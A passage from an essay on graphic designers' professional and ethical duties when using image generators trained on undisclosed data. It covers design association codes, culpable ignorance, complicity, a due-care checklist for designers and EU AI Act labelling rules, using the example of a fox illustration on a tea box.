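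A developer could also offer an indemnity as ordinary insurance without checking where its training images came from, so an indemnity does not prove that the developer examined its sources carefully. If it expected one successful claim per million generated pictures and paid at most $10,000 for each claim, the indemnity would cost it no more than one cent per picture, plus legal fees.

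## Professional duties when the sources are unknown

Designers have professional duties beyond those in their contracts. Design associations ask their members not to plagiarise, to credit other people's work and to be honest with clients. Some of these rules assume that designers know whose work they are using, but they don't when they use a generator whose training data is undisclosed.

### What the codes ask for

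AIGA, the American design association, last amended its 1994 *Standards of Professional Practice* in 2010. Under these standards, members may not accept instructions that involve infringing someone's property rights, or "consciously act in any manner involving any such infringement". They also may not claim sole credit for a design on which other designers collaborated, or make false claims in their work.

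*Professional conduct*, from the International Council of Design, a worldwide federation of design bodies, doesn't limit the duty to conscious infringement. When designers use other people's work, "permissions must be obtained, licenses procured, and credit given", even in countries where the law doesn't require it. The Council's *Professional Code of Conduct* is only guidance, though, and national bodies enforce their own codes.

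The American Graphic Artists Guild publishes *The Code of Fair Practice for the Graphic Communications Industry*, which goes back to 1948. Article 21 bans plagiarism of any artwork. Article 16 bans unauthorised copying even for "comping", which means making rough layouts to show a client. The code made no exception for photographs that would never be printed, which is relevant to designers who consider a generated mood board harmless for that reason.

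The newer guidance on AI varies a lot. AIGA's *Statement on AI* asks designers to disclose AI's role and respect copyright. It acknowledges concern about systems trained on designers' work without consent but doesn't tell members to avoid them. The Graphic Artists Guild's *Generative AI Ethical Use Guidelines* ask members to prefer generators with licensed or public-domain training data, to tell clients about any use of generative AI, and not to exploit an artist's style. Visual Artists Ireland's *Policy on Artificial Intelligence* accepts AI image generation as a legitimate medium. Illustration Québec's *Our position on artificial intelligence*, by contrast, holds that creative use of generative AI can't be ethical while the technology fails to respect copyright.

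The Association of Illustrators has aimed its demands mainly at developers. Its membership manager, Derek Brazell, told The Art Newspaper (2025) that "companies have not been transparent about which copyrighted works they used for training". According to Folio Art's *Artificial Intelligence, Illustrators and Copyright*, the association also recommends that illustrators explicitly forbid AI training on their work. This advice may protect an illustrator's own portfolio, but it doesn't cover which generator she may use for a commission.

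### The word "knowingly"

The most specific binding rule comes from RGD, an association of graphic designers that shares a code of ethics with two other Canadian bodies. In *Responsibilities to the intellectual property of others*, RGD's members promise not to "knowingly use tools" built on copyrighted work "without the permission of or fair compensation to the creators".

The rule, as first announced in RGD's *AI Best Practices are being added to our Code of Ethics* (2025), barred generators that don't fairly compensate the creators or owners of their training data. A generator trained on photographs released under open licences could have failed that test, because nobody was paid. The wording has since changed, and permission now seems to be enough.

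The word "knowingly" creates a harder problem. A member who has read Midjourney's admissions about consent and protected work can hardly claim ignorance, but one who hasn't read them arguably complies. The rule therefore gives members a reason not to read developers' declarations. It also favours developers that disclose as little as possible over those that admit what they did. RGD could close the gap by requiring members to make reasonable checks before using a generator. Criminal courts in several countries address a similar gap through the doctrine of "wilful blindness", which treats deliberate avoidance of knowledge as knowledge.

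Rules about credit assume even more knowledge. The Guild's guidelines ask members to "Credit source materials used in AI training", which nobody using Midjourney can do. Designers could do it for a generator trained on GPIC, the open collection that keeps an attribution line for each picture, but it would be absurd because the credits would run to 100 million lines and wouldn't show which pictures had influenced the fox. The next line tells members to ensure that AI "sources (cites?) its sources", and the bracketed question suggests that someone at the Guild was also unsure about this.

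AIGA's rule on sole credit also fits badly, because the fox illustrator didn't collaborate on the tea box. The designer can at least avoid claiming that she drew the fox.

A designer normally knows whether she used an image generator, so she can be honest with clients about it. RGD's *Responsibilities to clients & employers* require members to be transparent about how they use AI and recommend a written AI policy. A designer can follow both without knowing anything about the training data, as long as she says that she doesn't know.

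### When not knowing is a fault

The philosopher Holly Smith examined this kind of excuse in her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*. In her example, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read the journal issue that warned against the treatment. Smith separates the earlier failure to find out, which she calls the "benighting act", from the harmful act that follows. Whether we blame the doctor for the harm depends partly on how we judge his failure to read the journal.

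For the tea box, the answer depends on which fact the designer is missing:

- She could learn in ten minutes whether the developer admits to using work without permission. If she doesn't know, she didn't look.
- She could run an image search to see whether her fox resembles a published poster, although the search might miss it.
- She can't find out whether the poster was in the training data if the developer won't tell her. She committed no benighting act here.

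Asking would therefore have removed only part of the designer's ignorance. The objection that she could have chosen another tool covers more of it, because she goes ahead knowing that she lacks information, whereas Smith's doctor thought he was giving the right treatment. Her choice is closer to taking a risk with somebody else's property than to making an innocent mistake, though the risk can still be reasonable. A mood board that stays in the studio exposes other people to very little risk, while printing 20,000 boxes exposes them to much more.

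Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person knowingly did wrong. Many designers have done no such thing. They haven't opened a training summary because they have never heard of one, or because nobody at work reads them. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that even without such wrongdoing, a person can be blamed if she could reasonably have been expected to find out, given her abilities and opportunities.

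FitzPatrick's standard suits a profession better. A designer who uses an unlicensed font can't excuse herself by saying that nobody in her studio reads licences. But what we can reasonably expect of designers changes over time. Many of the EU summaries appeared only around August 2026, so a freelancer who hasn't found one by December has a better excuse than she will have in two years.

### Paying for the tool

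Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. The developer copied the fox poster before the designer subscribed, so she can't have helped with that. But her subscription helps pay for the next model, and on some services her uploads and ratings also become training data.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, where one bomber crew more or less would have changed almost nothing. His account fits an engineer who builds a crawler for training images well, but it doesn't fit a designer who generates a picture of a fox, because she doesn't intend to help anyone collect pictures.

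Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The factors they consider include how bad the main wrong is, what the contributor knew, how much she contributed and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A subscriber contributes little and doesn't share the purpose, but she knows a good deal once she has read the developer's admission. On this view, she is slightly complicit if training on the poster was wrong.

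Her most obvious defence is that one user makes no difference. At $30 a month she pays $360 a year, which no large developer would miss. Shelly Kagan's answer to this kind of defence, in a 2011 paper about consumers, relies on thresholds. Suppose a developer would start buying licences after losing $N$ customers over the issue. Someone who leaves has a chance of $1/N$ of being the one who tips the decision, and the effect of tipping it is $N$ times the average effect per customer, $h$:

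$$\frac{1}{N}\times Nh=h$$

With $N=10{,}000$, her departure would probably have no effect, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would have a large one. Mark Budolfson objects that real businesses have buffers and noisy information, so an ordinary customer's chance of affecting what they do may be far below $1/N$. He seems right about a single freelancer, but a company would find it much harder to ignore an agency that cancels 500 accounts or a publisher that bans its generator from all covers.

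The defence also applies only to the developer's conduct. When the illustrator's fox ends up on a tea box, it is there because one designer chose the picture and delivered it.

### Influence, lawfulness and lack of choice

Designers learn by looking at other people's work, and these codes don't require them to pay the people who influenced them. Someone who has studied 200 fox illustrations is free to draw another in the same flat colours. This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to a generator merely because it learned a style, though the Guild's guidelines discourage members from using generators to mimic an artist.

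The reply is weaker for the copying that happens before training. Article 11 of the Guild's older code forbids duplicating, archiving or scanning work without the artist's authorisation, and developers duplicate and archive millions of pictures, although the article's drafters had art buyers in mind, not web crawlers. A designer who uses a generator also loses the chance a human illustrator has to notice when a sketch is becoming too similar to a poster she remembers.

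Training may also turn out to be lawful, which would help a designer more under some codes than others. AIGA's rule is about infringement, so if training isn't infringement, using the generator doesn't by itself breach the rule. RGD's rule requires permission or payment, and fair use requires neither, so the same court ruling could leave a Canadian designer in breach. The Council expects designers to respect other people's rights whatever the local law. Lawfulness still has some ethical weight. If courts and legislators consider the artists' objections and decide that training needs no permission, a designer who relies on that decision has a defensible position on a disputed question.

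Freelancers may have the best excuse for using generators whose sources are unknown. AIGA expects a designer to correct an instruction that violates her ethical standards or to refuse the job, but refusing is much harder for someone who gets most of her income from one agency than for a studio with a waiting list. Pressure from employers is fairly common, judging by the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, and whoever applies it bears much of the blame. Even so, the designer usually has some options. If her agency insists on Midjourney, she can ask to use a generator trained only on licensed images and, if the agency says no, put her doubts in an email.

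### Fonts and stock photographs

Designers have long used material made by other people, and they routinely read the licence terms, pay and file the receipt. The Council names font and image licensing among a designer's legal obligations, and RGD's members promise to check licence agreements when they download copyrighted material. A font licence typically names the foundry and states whether the buyer may use the font on a website or in an app. A stock photograph typically comes with an item number, the contributor's name and terms for use on products.

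A designer who licenses a stock photograph doesn't verify that the contributor took it, because she trusts the library to have done so. Existing practice therefore requires her to read what the seller discloses and keep a record, not to know everything about where the material came from. Reading an image generator's terms and public summary is the same kind of chore, and there is no good reason to treat it as optional.

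A generator's terms differ from a font licence, which covers the font that the designer uses. The terms cover her relationship with the developer, but they don't give her permission from the illustrators whose pictures trained the model. The lack of a licence from them isn't a defect in every picture she makes, though, because most training pictures don't appear in the output at all. An unlicensed stock photograph, by contrast, is visible in the layout.

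Unknown sources also limit how a designer can put things right. Under RGD's code, if a stock or Creative Commons asset turns out to infringe, the designer agrees on compensation with the creator, publishes a correction if she can't add the credit, and warns other users she knows of. If the creator won't license the work, she stops using it. She could take all these steps for a near-copy of the fox once its illustrator had complained, but none of them for the training itself, because she doesn't know whom to pay.

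### Who can know and who can decide

It makes sense to expect most from whoever knows most and has the most control.

| Party | What it can know | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where it got its pictures and on what terms, if it kept records | What it trains on, blocks and publishes | Disclose sources, answer owners, block near-copies |
| Employer or agency | Developers' statements and terms; how staff work | Approved tools, budgets, deadlines | Vet generators by version, pay for suitable ones, accept refusals |
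| Client | Where the picture will appear and what a recall would cost | The brief, the fee, its rules on AI | State those rules before work starts |
| Designer | Her prompts, uploads and edits; what a search found | Which picture she delivers and what she says about it | Check, keep records, tell the client |

The Artists Rights Society's *Code of Conduct for Artificial Intelligence Developers* (2024) asks developers for systems that can identify the training material used for an output. The code is right to ask this of developers rather than designers, although no current method has proved reliable at the scale required.

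The American Institute of Architects has addressed the employer's responsibilities more fully than the design bodies discussed here. It asks firms to make someone responsible for overseeing AI and to write policies on approved systems and intellectual property (AIA, 2026). Architects remain accountable for all their work, including work produced with AI. A design studio could adopt both rules. A salaried designer who uses an approved tool shouldn't have to repeat her employer's research, but she would still have to check the images she generates. Freelancers have to research the tool and check the images themselves.

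Clients can make the designer's position harder by demanding certainty. The EU's IP Helpdesk (2024) advises companies that outsource design to include an originality commitment in the contract. That is sensible for the client, but it doesn't give the designer any more information about the generator.

### Reasonable care

None of these codes sets out a full procedure for using a closed generator, so the steps below are based on what a designer can know and control.

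| Step | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public summary and terms, and check their dates | Using a generator without noticing what its developer admits | The summary won't list individual pictures and may be wrong |
| Record the generator, version, date, prompt and references, and keep the untouched file | Being unable to show how she made the picture | The record can't show what was in the training data |
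| Leave out living artists' names and the titles of their works | Steering the generator towards one person's work | It can copy a picture that nobody named |
| Search for similar images, both whole and cropped | Delivering a near-copy of a published picture | Search engines miss many small portfolios and partial copies |
| Tell the client what she used and what she doesn't know | Misleading the client, who can then refuse or choose another method | The picture may still infringe, and the illustrator agreed to nothing |

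How much a search achieves depends on how often generators copy. Take the 1.2% of outputs that Somepalli and colleagues flagged when they ran real users' prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1, and suppose that a search would catch 60% of such copies and never flag a harmless picture. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the picture is a copy is

$$\frac{0.012\times 0.4}{0.012\times 0.4+0.988}\approx 0.5\%$$

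If each picture has a 1.2% chance of being a copy, a designer who delivers 100 pictures a year has a 70% chance of delivering at least one. Cutting the risk per picture by 60% lowers that to 38%. Both results assume that the pictures are independent of each other. The 1.2% comes from an old model and includes some false alarms, and the 60% is a guess. But even a modest risk per picture adds up for anyone who uses a generator every week.

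The note to the client can be short: "I made the fox with this generator. The version and date are attached. The developer doesn't list its training pictures, so I can't tell you whose work it learned from. An image search found no close match." This is more useful than the label "AI-assisted", which gives the client no information about sources. RGD's *Responsibilities related to my intellectual property* also recommends explaining to clients what rights they get in work that uses generative AI.

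A sketch that stays in the studio probably needs only a record of the tool and prompt, while a logo or a long print run justifies all five steps. If the client can't accept the remaining risk, the designer should draw the fox herself or commission an illustrator.

### What an AI label tells the public

Article 50 of the EU AI Act adds separate duties for finished pictures. Developers must put a machine-readable mark on their generators' output, and people who use AI professionally must visibly label deep fakes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Developers of generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the marks, a grace period that has just ended. The maximum fines are the same as for the training-data summary. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, but Lewis Silkin's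 *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the main change as a delay for high-risk systems, which a different part of the law covers.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to add a visible label. The duty falls on the deployer, the Act's term for whoever decides how to use the generator. If the tea company commissions the packaging and leaves the method to the designer, she is the deployer, unless she works for an agency, under its responsibility and control, in which case the agency is. A designer outside the EU also has the duty if she expects people in the EU to see the picture, for instance because she posts it on the open web.

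Under the Act, a deep fake resembles real or plausible people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cartoon fox reading under a lamp almost certainly doesn't qualify. The Commission gives a video of mice arguing about cheese as an example of an advertisement that needs no label. A photorealistic picture that makes the tea look better than it is could well count. The designer would then have to add a label that people can see without special tools, and the developer's hidden mark wouldn't be enough. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* explains that the label must contain the letters "AI" under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules.

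Such a picture of a cup of tea gets the same "AI" label whether it comes from a licensed-only generator or one trained on scraped photographs. The fox gets no visible label from either generator, even if it closely copies the illustrator's poster.

Like Content Credentials, the hidden mark concerns only the finished file and doesn't reveal the generator's sources. According to the European Commission's guidelines, developers don't have to keep a full record of where that file came from and how it was changed. An illustrator who finds the mark in the tea company's file can prove that a generator made the fox, but she still has to ask the developer whether the generator was trained on her fox.
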